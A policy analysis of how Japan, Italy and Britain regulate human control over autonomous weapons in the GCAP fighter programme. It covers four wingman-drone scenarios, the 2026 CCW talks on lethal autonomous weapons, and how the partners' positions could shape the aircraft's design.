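3. **A veto.** The wingman's software proposes a shot and fires after five seconds unless the pilot objects.
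4. **A substitute.** The pilot approves one bomber. The data link fails, the wingman loses track of that bomber, and it fires at another aircraft that it has labelled a hostile bomber.

### The words that decide

Japan tests its own projects against Requirement A-2. In the Ministry of Defense's English version, a project fails if it is an autonomous weapon with lethal force that operates "completely without human involvement". An explanatory sentence describes such a weapon as lacking "an appropriate level of human judgment" and unable to operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

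Italy's category of LAWS covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets "without further human intervention". Italy would ban those that nobody can use in compliance with IHL and regulate the rest. The case for focusing on selection is strong. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon.

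On 4 September 2026, the members of the CCW reached consensus on the basic elements for defining LAWS, the Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. Before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, clarified borderline cases by recording how the group understood its working description, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Classification depends on what a system "is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. A system falls outside the description if the people running the attack choose a specific target or a specific group, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". It falls within the description if they only name a class and the system picks the objects within it.

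British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". Live supervision can provide this, and so can "the setting of a system's operational parameters".

### Two readings of Japan's wording

Reviewers could read A-2 in two ways, and the difference affects three of the four cases.

On the cumulative reading, a weapon fails only if it has no human involvement, no appropriate level of human judgement and no responsible chain of command. An officer who activates a wingman on a superior's orders supplies the involvement and the chain of command, so the wingman passes regardless of what it then attacks. On the strict reading, a weapon fails if it lacks any one of the three, so a wingman would fail if the officer who activated it had no idea what it was likely to attack.

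The English text joins the missing judgement and the missing chain of command with "and", which favours the cumulative reading. The ministry took the sentence from Japan's 2024 working paper, which uses "or" between this category and weapons that nobody could use lawfully (Japan, 2024). Because the paper uses "or" for alternatives, "and" presumably means that both judgement and a chain of command must be missing. The word "completely" also supports this reading, since someone who activates a weapon is at least somewhat involved.

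The main support for the strict reading comes from the questions that reviewers must answer. Japan's Ministry of Defense has them check whether a concept allows appropriate human judgement to intervene and ensures operation within a responsible chain of command. The answer is yes only if both conditions are met, whereas the requirement, read cumulatively, excludes a weapon only if neither is met. A wingman with a clear chain of command but no appropriate human judgement over its attacks would therefore satisfy the requirement on that reading but fail the question. The ministry calls these questions "criteria", so a reviewer can hardly ignore a failed one.

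The Japanese original from Japan's Ministry of Defense tends to support the same reading, since it presents the two absences as features of any weapon that human involvement does not reach. But a reviewer could also read the connecting phrase *yō na* ("of a kind that") as limiting the category to weapons with both absences.

The strict reading is probably better for the ministry's own reviews, because reviewers have to answer the questions they are given. A project office could reply that the questions only test the requirement and cannot widen it. The cumulative reading is stronger for the weapons that Japan wants other countries to give up, because the working paper has no list of questions.

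### Case 1: the pilot approves each shot

All three governments allow this arrangement. The pilot's approval counts as human involvement on either reading of A-2, and it satisfies British policy as long as the pilot has a real chance to assess the target. Under Italy's definition, the wingman is not acting as a LAWS, because the pilot chose the specific target.

It is less certain whether the same wingman counts as a LAWS if it also has a mode for attacking without approval. The chair made capability decisive, which suggests that the aircraft is a LAWS even when its pilot approves every shot. But the exclusion for specific targets depends on what people do in a particular attack, so the aircraft's classification may change from one attack to the next.

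Britain has argued both sides of this point. In 2024 its defence ministry objected to a House of Lords definition that depended on what a weapon could do. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that, at the September 2026 talks, India wanted the description to cover systems "designed to" attack in this way instead of systems that "can". Britain proposed keeping "can", according to a delegate in another United Nations transcript. That wording would cover a wingman with an unsupervised mode, even if nobody intended to use that mode.

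Moving the software to another aircraft would not change the label either. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) had warned that the phrase "an integrated combination" could suggest that all the functions must be in one physical unit. In September the chair proposed simpler wording, in which the weapons and components "operate together". A pair made up of a fighter that selected targets and a wingman that fired at them would fit this description.

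### Case 2: the pilot approves a class of target

The pilot knows what kind of aircraft the wingman may attack, but cannot know everything that will fly into the square. An airliner cruising at 900 km/h crosses the 40 km square in 2 minutes 40 seconds and covers 150 km in ten minutes. To be sure that no airliner will enter within ten minutes, the pilot would need to know about all traffic up to 150 km beyond the edges, an area about sixty times the size of the square.

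Italy would call this wingman a LAWS, because "hostile bombers" is a class and the wingman picks the individual aircraft. Italy would probably still permit it. The pilot's order specifies a type of target, an area and a time, and the wingman has only two missiles, which together cover most of the limits Italy supports. The draft that the GGE on LAWS discussed in March 2026 called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for the system to deactivate itself, so a wingman that stopped attacking after ten minutes might comply even without a working link. Near a busy airport, though, the order could still break the draft rule against using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

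The wingman would not be a LAWS if the pilot had picked out a particular formation instead. Bangladesh objected that the wording of this exception could let a system choose individual targets within a group, and wanted humans to determine each one. The chair's recorded understanding requires humans to identify the group, but not each target within it.

Britain would probably reach the same practical result as Italy without using the label. The pilot has set the operational parameters, so the remaining question is whether they suit the airspace.

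The cumulative reading allows the wingman under A-2. On the strict reading, reviewers must decide whether approving a class of target is an "appropriate level" of judgement. The working paper supports the project office here, because the order sets the limits on target type, time and area that Japan wants for the weapons it would keep. Japan would have little reason to propose these limits if it thought they could never amount to appropriate judgement.

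The argument for rejecting the project rests on the review question of whether judgement can "intervene". The Japanese verb, *kaizai suru*, describes something that lies between two other things. Here the pilot's judgement comes before the wingman finds any target, and no human judgement comes between the wingman's choice of a bomber and the launch. A panel could therefore reject the project without misreading the guideline, particularly if the concept allowed such orders over busy airspace.

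Japan's diplomats seem fairly comfortable with orders of this kind. At the September talks, their delegate spoke favourably of an American proposal to add "including by setting criteria to engage a target" to the sub-paragraph on how humans determine targets. If states had accepted setting criteria as a way of choosing a specific target, the wingman in case 2 might not have counted as a LAWS.

### Case 3: the wingman fires unless the pilot objects

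Five seconds may be too long when a missile is approaching, but it is very little time to tell whether a distant aircraft is a bomber or an airliner. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 900 km/h close the distance by 2.5 km in five seconds. If they started 80 km apart, the pilot could take thirty seconds to decide and they would still be 65 km apart. If five wingmen proposed a shot at the same moment, five seconds would give the pilot one second for each.

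A more serious problem is that the wingman fires whenever it receives no objection, even if jamming blocked the pilot's objection or the proposal never reached the cockpit. Designers could avoid this by making the wingman hold fire until it receives confirmation that the pilot has seen the proposal. Even then, a pilot busy with another threat might see the proposal but have no time to think about it.

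Italy would probably call this wingman a LAWS because it can complete an attack without any human action. The pilot might claim to have determined the specific target by watching the proposal and letting the shot proceed. That claim is plausible if the pilot had studied the track for a minute beforehand, but not if the pilot was looking elsewhere. Italy would permit the system within the same limits as in case 2.

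This result worries countries that depend on automatic air defence. Czechia told the September session that the description should not automatically include defensive systems operating "under strict time constraints", such as those that protect vehicles from incoming missiles. Italy wants to leave such exclusions to later negotiations.

British policy counts live supervision as human involvement if it suits the context. The ministry could easily defend a veto window of five seconds or less for a wingman protecting itself from a missile. It would have more trouble defending a decision to give a pilot only five seconds to veto an attack on a crewed aircraft 80 km away.

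On the cumulative reading of A-2, the wingman passes because a pilot supervises it. It probably passes on the strict reading too, because the concept allows human judgement to intervene and Japan already relies on supervised systems such as Patriot and Aegis. But those systems mainly defend against missiles and aircraft that are already attacking, so they are weak precedents for a wingman used to attack.

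The technical reviewers check under B-1 whether the operator can intervene at an appropriate time, but failing their review does not automatically end a project. The legal and policy reviewers would therefore be taking a risk if they left the assessment of the five seconds to their technical colleagues.

### Case 4: the wingman attacks a substitute

The result depends on what the pilot approved. If the pilot knew the wingman would look for another bomber after losing the link, and approved that too, this case is the same as case 2 with the link cut. The rest of this discussion assumes the pilot approved an attack on one bomber only, so no human chose the aircraft that the missile hits.

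Italy has the clearest grounds for objecting. The wingman selected its own target, which makes it a LAWS, and also changed its mission. The Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament supports requiring a human to intervene when mission parameters change significantly, and the bomber's identity is the most important parameter in a mission to destroy one particular bomber.

The word "significantly" leaves some room for argument, and Reaching Critical Will reported concern about it at the March 2026 session. A government might say that switching the target from one bomber to its neighbour in the same formation changes very little. Turkey, which is not a GCAP partner, put on record that the September text does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised. Both arguments are weak if the pilot authorised an attack on only one aircraft.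 But if the pilot authorised an attack on the whole formation, the wingman could attack the neighbour without changing its mission.

During the September session, the chair proposed that humans should determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target, because he was concerned about systems that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets. Under that wording, even a wingman that lost its link and destroyed the approved bomber half an hour later might be a LAWS, because it chose when to fire.

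Britain would probably refuse to develop a wingman that behaved this way by design. Setting operational parameters counts as human involvement, but here they covered one aircraft and the attack fell outside them. The draft articles that Britain sponsored with Japan support the same conclusion, because they require a commander to intend to strike "specific or potential targets" and the pilot did not intend to strike the substitute.

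Whether Japan's wording allows this case depends almost entirely on how it is read. On the cumulative reading, the wingman probably passes, because a pilot directed it, chose its first target and answered to a commander. That result is the best argument against the cumulative reading, since a weapon could disregard the only choice a human had made and still meet a requirement about human involvement. On the strict reading, the wingman fails because nobody exercised any judgement about the second aircraft. The Japanese phrase about weapons that human involvement "does not reach" also fits this case unusually well, because the pilot's orders can no longer reach the wingman.

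Japan could object on other grounds even if its reviewers preferred the cumulative reading. The working paper warns against unintended engagements, "including those caused by loss of system control", and states that the most important purpose of human involvement is to let commanders and operators use weapons as they intend.

The table gives the results for a bomber with a crew on board.

| Case | Japan's A-2, cumulative reading | Japan's A-2, strict reading | Italy | Britain |
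|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pilot approves each shot | Passes | Passes | Not acting as a LAWS; general IHL applies | Allows it |
| 2. Pilot approves a class in a 40 km square for ten minutes | Passes | Uncertain: is approving a class an "appropriate level" of judgement? | LAWS; permits it within limits if users can anticipate the effects | Allows it if the parameters suit the airspace |
| 3. Wingman fires unless the pilot objects within five seconds | Passes | Probably passes; five seconds may be too short | Probably a LAWS; permits it within limits | Allows it if five seconds suits the context |
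| 4. Wingman attacks a substitute after the link fails | Probably passes | Fails | LAWS; the change of target breaks a rule Italy supports | Probably refuses it |

### If nobody is on board the target

The English version of A-2 concerns an autonomous weapon "with lethal force". If the hostile aircraft were uncrewed attack drones instead of bombers, a project office could argue that destroying them would not be lethal, and that Japan could therefore develop a wingman to hunt drones without any human involvement.

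The Japanese text makes that argument harder. It refers to something that "possesses lethality" (*chishisei o yū suru*), which describes the weapon rather than a particular use of it. A missile that can kill a bomber's crew possesses lethality even when someone fires it at a drone. On this reading, A-2 is close to the Italian position, under which a system that is "lethal by nature" remains a LAWS even when a force uses it only to damage objects. Japan's wording is less clear about a small interceptor built only to destroy drones. It could kill a person, but a reviewer might not consider it a lethal weapon.

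Diplomats had the same difficulty with the phrase in September, when the chair proposed adding "with lethal force" to the working description. Australia took this to require only that a system be capable of lethal force, so the description would still cover lethal weapons used in a non-lethal way. Panama's delegate objected that IHL does not define the term, and asked whether the description would exclude a weapon that severed a civilian's limb but did not kill them. If Australia's reading also applies to the English words in A-2, they agree with the Japanese original.

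British policy on weapons that "identify, select and attack targets" applies whether or not the target has a crew, but this could still affect how much human involvement is appropriate. The ministry would find it easier to justify a short veto period, or a large approved area, if the wingman could attack only drones.

The wingman must first recognise that the target is a drone. On radar, a large drone may resemble a small crewed aircraft, and some future fighters may fly either with or without a pilot. A government that reduced the pilot's role in attacks on uncrewed aircraft would be relying on software to make the distinction that justified the reduction. If the software mistook a crewed aircraft for a drone, the attack could kill someone without any human having checked the target.

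In case 4, switching to a substitute target could quickly change the wingman's category. Suppose the pilot approves an attack on a drone, the link fails, and the wingman fires at a crewed bomber instead. If "lethal force" depended on the target, the wingman would be outside A-2 when the pilot approved the attack but might come under it by the time it fired. Under the Italian approach, the wingman would be a lethal system throughout, and it would be very hard to describe the switch from an uncrewed aircraft to a crewed one as insignificant.

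### Different labels, and one possible difference in outcome

All three governments would let a pilot use a wingman that needs approval for each target. They also have reasons to reject one that replaces the pilot's target with its own, although Japan would need grounds other than A-2 if its reviewers read the requirement cumulatively.

The disagreement about the five-second veto is mostly about what to call the wingman. Italy would probably classify it as a LAWS, while Japan and Britain would focus on whether the pilot was involved enough. All three could permit the arrangement for defence against missiles, and all would have reason to object if it left a pilot too little time to recognise an airliner. The classification still has some practical effect, because Italy supports a specific set of measures for LAWS, including a means of deactivation and the rule against significant changes to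 the mission. A British team might adopt the same measures, but under the 2022 policy it would decide whether the context requires them.

The governments could reach substantially different outcomes when a pilot approves a class of target. Italy and Britain would accept the wingman in case 2 but restrict where and when a pilot could give such an order. Japan would do much the same on the cumulative reading. On the strict reading, its reviewers could find the concept ineligible, and the ministry would then cancel the project before anyone built a prototype.

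The two readings of A-2 therefore differ more than Italy and Britain do in any of the four cases. The ministry has not published a review that shows which reading it uses, and Japanese diplomats' comments in Geneva do not bind its reviewers. To find out whether Japan could develop the wingman in case 2, Italian and British officials would have to ask the ministry how much judgement a pilot exercises by approving a square on a map.

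## Whether the limits should become binding law

Apart from IHL, the limits that Japan, Italy and Britain observe on autonomous weapons are national policies, and each government can change its own without asking the other two. A new protocol to the CCW would turn some of these limits into law for the states that joined it. Italy has favoured a protocol. Japan wrote in its 2024 working paper that what is needed is "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". Britain wants the talks to continue under the CCW, but in its September 2026 statement on the next steps it took no position on whether they should end in a treaty. In November 2026 the CCW's members postponed that question until 2028 at the earliest.

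### Three views of a treaty

The main advantage of a treaty, which Italy prefers, is that it is harder to abandon than a policy. Japan's defence ministry, for example, replaced its AI strategy after little more than two years. A state can leave a CCW protocol too, but under Article 9 of the convention it must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

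A treaty would also give its members a common text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting on 8 September 2026, Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and New Zealand argued that common obligations would strengthen compliance with IHL. Austria's worry is realistic even among close partners, since Japan's Requirement A-2 alone has two plausible readings.

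Japan's case against insisting on a treaty rests on the argument in its 2024 paper that effective rules in a severe security environment have to come from consensus and involve every relevant country, including those with advanced technology. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) defends the Japanese view, pointing out that a protocol binds only the states that join. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee urged CCW members to move to negotiations on LAWS. Russia, North Korea, the United States, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A protocol that only its supporters joined could therefore restrict Japan but not its neighbours Russia, North Korea and China.

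Singapore made a similar argument at the September meeting. It called a legally binding instrument the "gold standard", but thought one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using LAWS did not join.

This is a serious argument, but it overstates Japan's exposure. Under Article 7 of the convention, members of a protocol must follow its rules toward one another, but toward an outside state only if that state accepts and applies them. In a war with a country that had stayed out, Japan would not normally have to follow the protocol's rules on use, although any ban on developing a weapon would apply in peacetime whoever Japan's enemies were. Japan has already renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons without waiting for its neighbours, so a protocol that went no further would mainly remove its freedom to reverse that decision. If Russia is willing to accept a set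 of rules, that may be because they would restrict it very little.

Japan worries about states that stay outside a treaty. Britain's defence ministry, in its 2024 reply to the Lords committee, worried about adversaries that call for legal limits and then ignore them. Cheating would be easy, because an inspector examining a wingman drone could not tell whether its software waits for a pilot's approval. However, a non-binding text would be no easier to check. Britain also belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, so it does not treat verification as essential to every arms treaty.

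### From the December draft to the September elements

The year's negotiations began from a draft that the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, issued on 18 December 2025. It prohibited some uses of LAWS and listed measures that states "should" take to control other uses. The GGE's version also required states to take the prohibitions and measures into account in "the design, development, and use" of LAWS. States were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that could not be used lawfully, except for the few they needed for training and countermeasures.

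By 4 September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the draft or a similar version, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 members. Britain had not joined the first joint statement to this effect, in September 2025.

But the GGE works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Its last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. On the Friday evening the chair "stopped the clock" so that the session could continue past its deadline. It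 ended in the early hours of Saturday, though the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, carries Friday's date.

### What the adopted elements contain

The report consists mainly of a "set of elements" for a future instrument. Its description of LAWS includes the timing condition the chair proposed during the session. According to 日本時事新聞, the description excludes a system when the people running the attack determine both the specific target and the timing.

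On prohibited systems, the elements keep the two-tier structure that Italy wanted. France and Spain said so after the adoption, and Human Rights Watch confirms that the text restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the September meeting that the report recalls general principles without translating them into specific guidance for people who develop and use these weapons. The text also omits two bans the ICRC had wanted, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

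The elements are more substantial on human control. They treat "control and human judgment" as necessary for complying with the law in armed conflict. Italy's delegate said people may exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly. The elements call on states to keep LAWS under a responsible human chain of command and to set suitable limits on an operation's scale, targets, duration and area. States should also be able to stop or disable the system as far as feasible, and should counter automation bias and bias in data and AI models. Responsibility for using a LAWS "cannot be transferred to machines".

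Several provisions did not survive the session:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted elements |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and measures into account | References removed |
| Changes that a system makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | No such rule |
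| Review of significant modifications | States should review them for compliance with IHL | Left for later talks |
| Ethical considerations | Humans should have due regard for them | Reference removed |

The session also removed language on predictability, reliability and traceability, which Ireland said had been in the chair's revision of 5 June.

The missing prohibition in the first row matters less to the GCAP partners than it seems, because all three belong to Additional Protocol I, which already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the law requires. They lose only a clause applying that rule explicitly to autonomous weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of the rule on changing missions. Among the measures Italy supports, that rule was also the clearest basis for objecting to a wingman that loses its link and attacks a substitute target instead of the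 aircraft its pilot approved. After the session, Norway and France both regretted that the text did not address changes to missions. The rule may have been dropped within hours of the adoption, since Turkey was still recording how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters on the last day, according to another United Nations transcript.

Turkey's statement also helps to explain how such divided governments reached consensus. Turkey accepted the elements on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations, that the paragraphs using "must" only reflected duties each state already had, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Austria and Brazil accepted the same text because they regarded it as a basis for negotiating such an instrument.

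### What the three partners said in September

Italy, Japan and Britain all welcomed the elements. Italy told the meeting on 8 September that it had started the process "with a higher level of ambition", but it valued the description of LAWS and the recognition of human judgement and control. It said that states could refine the description "in the negotiation of a future instrument". It also hoped the Review Conference would bring progress towards "effective multilateral governance". On 7 September, the Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the CCW the "natural forum" for the subject and aligned itself with a European Union statement.

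Italy did not ask for a binding protocol in either statement. This does not show that it has given up its preference for one, but other states were more direct. New Zealand asked for negotiations and said it favoured a legally binding result. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, and that it would work towards a different mandate if other states could not agree to that.

Japan called for "universal and effective norms" and wanted the GGE to continue its work towards "rules that can command consensus". It stressed that the CCW includes the major players and that the discussion must balance humanitarian and security considerations. This is close to its 2024 position, but its delegate did not repeat the line about binding law. Japan's argument does not exclude a treaty, because a protocol that the United States, Russia and China all joined would meet its standard for participation.

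Britain looked forward to a new mandate that "builds on the results" of the GGE, and wanted an approach that would command broad support and preserve the consensus. Its delegate did not mention legal form, so the government could accept either a protocol or a non-binding text without contradicting this statement. Its known objection is to a ban that would constrain Britain more than its adversaries.

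A good reason to put consensus first is that a text that includes the United States and Russia covers far more of the world's autonomous weapons than one that excludes them. But consensus also lets a single government decide how strong the text will be, as Russia showed two months later.

### The Review Conference in November

States came to the conference with different plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with LAWS, proposed finishing a draft protocol in 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a text as technology and military practice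 changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Magnus Løvold, who writes about the laws of war and openly criticises the result, describes the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A clear majority initially backed a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the operative parts of that proposal were in square brackets, meaning states had not agreed on them. On Friday the text became a mandate for a "framework protocol", and overnight this changed to a mandate for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

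At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The final decision gives the GGE ten days of meetings a year, starting on 1 March 2027, to draw up an instrument without deciding its nature in advance. The group must consider how IHL applies to LAWS, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs to be codified or developed. It will report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028 and recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the September elements.

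Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. His view has some merit, because the GGE was previously mandated to work only on elements of an instrument and is now mandated to work on the instrument itself. But the group must also agree on its recommendation by consensus, so the governments that blocked treaty negotiations in 2026 can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

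The partners' role is less well documented. None of the three was among the seven states that wanted a protocol in 2027 or the five that opposed the October resolution. Japan attended the conference, but 日本時事新聞 could not confirm from published documents what it said there. Løvold and Jurist identify Russia and the United States as the main obstacles and do not report what Italy or Britain argued. Any of the partners could have blocked the decision and none did, but their acceptance of a compromise at the end of an all-night meeting is weak evidence of what they wanted.

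Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Groups of willing states did this after CCW talks failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines, and later one on cluster munitions, negotiating separate treaties without the major military powers. Britain, Italy and Japan eventually joined both. All three said in September that they wanted to work on LAWS within the CCW, so they would probably not lead an effort outside it, but their history suggests they might join a treaty written by others.

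### What a protocol would change for GCAP

If all three partners joined a protocol, they would be bound by the same legal minimum, whatever their separate policies. At present, Japan's defence ministry can revise Requirement A-2, and Britain's can replace its 2022 policy while the fighter is still in development. The other partners could object, but not on legal grounds. Under a protocol, a government that went below the minimum would break a legal commitment to the other two partners and to every other member.

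The partners could also agree a common rule among themselves and write it into the aircraft's requirements through GIGO. That would be much quicker and would not need Russia's consent. But the three governments could quietly relax the rule later, for instance to win an export order, and outsiders might never know it had existed.

If Italy joined a protocol and the others stayed out, Italy would have legal duties that its partners did not share. The effect on the common aircraft would depend on what the protocol covered. A rule about use would apply to Italian pilots and commanders. A rule like the one in the December draft against transferring unlawful LAWS could also affect what Leonardo supplied to Britain and Japan. The September elements no longer cover design and development, which makes such conflicts less likely but also makes the elements less useful to engineers who are now deciding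 what the software will be able to do.

The timing is also awkward, because the partners are settling key requirements during Edgewing's current contract, which ends in 2027, a year before the GGE has to recommend a legal form. Any CCW protocol would then enter into force only six months after twenty states had consented to it. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years from adoption in October 1995 to entry into force in July 1998. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would enter into force in the second half of 2031, before the fighter enters service but long after its designers had begun work on the functions the protocol would regulate.

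What a binding protocol requires matters more than when it is adopted. A protocol that repeated the September elements would require a chain of command and suitable limits on targets, time and area, which the three governments already support in some form. It would not include the December draft's rule against a system significantly changing its own mission, so it would be less explicit than that draft about the wingman that attacks a substitute target. It would also not settle whether approving a class of target is enough human judgement under A-2, because Japan could still demand more of its own projects than the protocol did. A binding version of the December draft would bring the partners' positions closer together, but that draft failed to win consensus.

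## Whether the three positions limit the aircraft's design

A government's position on autonomous weapons affects the GCAP fighter only if that government turns it into a requirement for Edgewing, or refuses to help pay for a function that its partners want. The partners have not published the requirements, so outsiders cannot check whether either has happened. But the founding treaty, officials' statements and the three countries' drone plans give a fair idea of where a national limit could affect the design and where each air force could make its own choices.

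### How GIGO sets a requirement

The GCAP Convention contains nothing about artificial intelligence, autonomy or human control of weapons. The closest provision, Article 61, requires the governments to carry out the Convention in accordance with international law. This includes IHL, which binds them anyway, but it does not include Japan's refusal to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons or Britain's 2022 policy.

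GIGO sets the aircraft's overall capability requirements, as The Japan Times (2023) reported when ministers signed the treaty. Articles 7 and 12 suggest roughly the following process:

1. Each government states what it needs, and the GCAP Agency tries to combine the three lists into one.
2. The Steering Committee settles the requirements.
3. The Agency breaks these down into technical requirements, groups them into contract packages and signs the contracts.
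4. If a requirement proves impossible to meet, the Agency takes it back to the committee with a proposed solution.

Suppose Japan wanted a pilot to choose every target that a wingman attacks. Its delegation would raise this in the committee. If the others agreed, Agency staff might translate it into a rule that Edgewing could build and test, such as one that stops the fighter's computer from sending a firing command until the pilot has selected a track. Edgewing could not test a requirement for "appropriate" judgement, so the practical meaning of a national policy would depend heavily on the officials who wrote the technical version.

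Article 15 forbids the governments from influencing Agency staff in their duties. Japan nominated Masami Oka as the Agency's first chief executive, according to a joint ministerial statement published by the UK government, but it is not allowed to use him to promote its own policy on weapons.

Witnesses have described the requirements as both agreed and unfinished. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025) records that Richard Berthon, the British defence ministry's director of future combat air, said in February 2024 that the partners had agreed the system requirements. A month earlier, a witness at another House of Commons hearing had said that the requirements were not fully defined, and that the partners meant to settle them as late as feasible to stay flexible. Both statements can be true if the partners had agreed on their broad needs and left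 the details open. The head of the Royal Air Force said those needs included longer range, a larger payload, better stealth and the ability to combine large amounts of information. He did not mention who may fire, but his list was not meant to be complete.

### Whether one partner can block a requirement

The Convention does not settle this. Article 7 leaves the Steering Committee's decision processes to "a further arrangement" between the governments, and that arrangement does not appear to be public.

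The Convention requires all three governments to agree before the committee creates a subcommittee or lets the Agency negotiate with a possible new member, and before they admit a member, amend the treaty or dissolve GIGO. The word "unanimous" in those provisions is only weak evidence that ordinary decisions need less than unanimity, because Article 7 expressly postpones the rule for ordinary decisions. It would also be strange if two governments could overrule the third on how the aircraft uses weapons but needed its consent to set up a subcommittee.

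Even if its partners could outvote it, a government would have other ways to resist. GCAP proceeds phase by phase, so a government could hold back its approval or money for the next phase. This can be effective. In spring 2026, Britain unintentionally held up the main contract because its investment plan was late. A government can also leave after consultations and twelve months' notice. No court or arbitrator would decide a dispute over the Convention's meaning, because Article 57 provides only for consultation.

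The partners have nevertheless tried to limit this kind of obstruction. Brian Phillipson, a former head of the company that manages the Eurofighter Typhoon, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that all four Typhoon governments had to ratify some decisions that were industry's responsibility. He called this an "ideal opportunity" for people to use the programme as leverage in unrelated disputes. Airforce Technology reported that Tim Rowntree, who once ran a European arms procurement agency, urged the GCAP governments to accept a "responsibility to agree". In its March 2025 reply to the committee, the British government promised quick decisions "at the appropriate level", but wanted GIGO to have ways to involve the home governments when necessary.

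A government could therefore probably stop a function that it publicly opposed, such as a wingman that attacks without any human involvement. It would find it harder to control the many small choices that determine how much time and information a pilot has, because the Agency and Edgewing are supposed to make those choices without asking the national governments.

### Whether Japan's guideline covers the fighter

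Japan's Ministry of Defense has not made clear whether its 2025 guideline on AI applies to GCAP, and the guideline does not mention the programme. It arguably should apply, because the ministry wrote it for research and development of defence equipment that uses AI, which will include the fighter, and because Japan is paying for the work and will fly the aircraft.

However, the procedure is poorly suited to a joint project. The ministry can cancel a project of its own that fails Requirement A-2, but GIGO, a separate legal entity that signs its own contracts, runs GCAP. A Japanese panel could not cancel the fighter and could at most advise the ministry to object in the Steering Committee, ask for a different Japanese version or withdraw from the programme.

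The guideline also may not apply to GCAP, because Japan was already working on the fighter when the guideline took effect in June 2025. For such projects, the ministry promised only to consider "individual responses." It could still treat each new phase of GCAP as a new project, and a review would make sense before Japan approves a phase, when it can still refuse. Later Japanese upgrades would be easier to bring under the guideline than the original joint design.

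If the ministry did apply the guideline, at least some of the fighter's software should go to the legal and policy reviewers. The British government told the House of Commons Defence Committee that AI in the fighter would direct sensors, sort data and analyse "high-intensity combat situations". Such analysis can change what a pilot shoots at, so it should count as affecting a weapon.

Requirement B-4, on verifiable data and algorithms, would be harder to meet, because much of this material may belong to foreign companies. Kington reported in July 2026 that Edgewing was expected to pass contracts for the electronics and engines on to consortia from the three countries. If Leonardo's British branch, which leads British work on the sensors, trained software on Royal Air Force radar recordings to recognise aircraft, Japanese reviewers would want to know what those recordings contained. But Leonardo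 might consider its method a trade secret, and the air force might have classified the recordings.

Article 5 of the Convention would help somewhat, because it requires the governments to support sharing information "generated within the GCAP" with each other, as far as their laws and national security interests allow. This should cover software that engineers write for the fighter, but probably not recordings that an air force made years earlier for another purpose. The companies also plan to develop joint intellectual property, which should make new code easier to inspect. If Britain still withheld the recordings, Japan could test the finished software on its own radar data. These tests would reveal many errors but not their causes, so they would satisfy B-4 only in part.

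Britain has the same problem with its partners' AI, because its rules require an official to be satisfied with foreign AI before British forces use it. All three countries therefore have a reason to reach an early agreement on what companies must disclose.

Japan's Ministry of Defense does not appear to have published a review of the fighter or explained which "individual response" it chose for GCAP. It may not have decided. The advisers on its science and technology board wrote in an April 2026 report that rule-making for AI in equipment had only just begun, and that the ministry would need to keep revising the rules as it gained experience.

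### If the strictest partner sets the common design

The strictest partner's position on human control might determine the design for all three partners, each air force might choose its own level of control within a common design, or the positions might already be close enough that no partner has to compromise.

One argument is that the strictest partner will prevail, because Japan refuses to develop certain weapons as well as to use them, so it cannot easily help pay for a function it rules out and then promise to leave it switched off. Article 11 of the Convention also supports this argument, since it requires the Agency to work "whilst maintaining compliance with all regulatory requirements relevant in each Party". And because Japan urgently needs the aircraft by 2035, the partners might leave out a disputed function rather than spend a year arguing about it.

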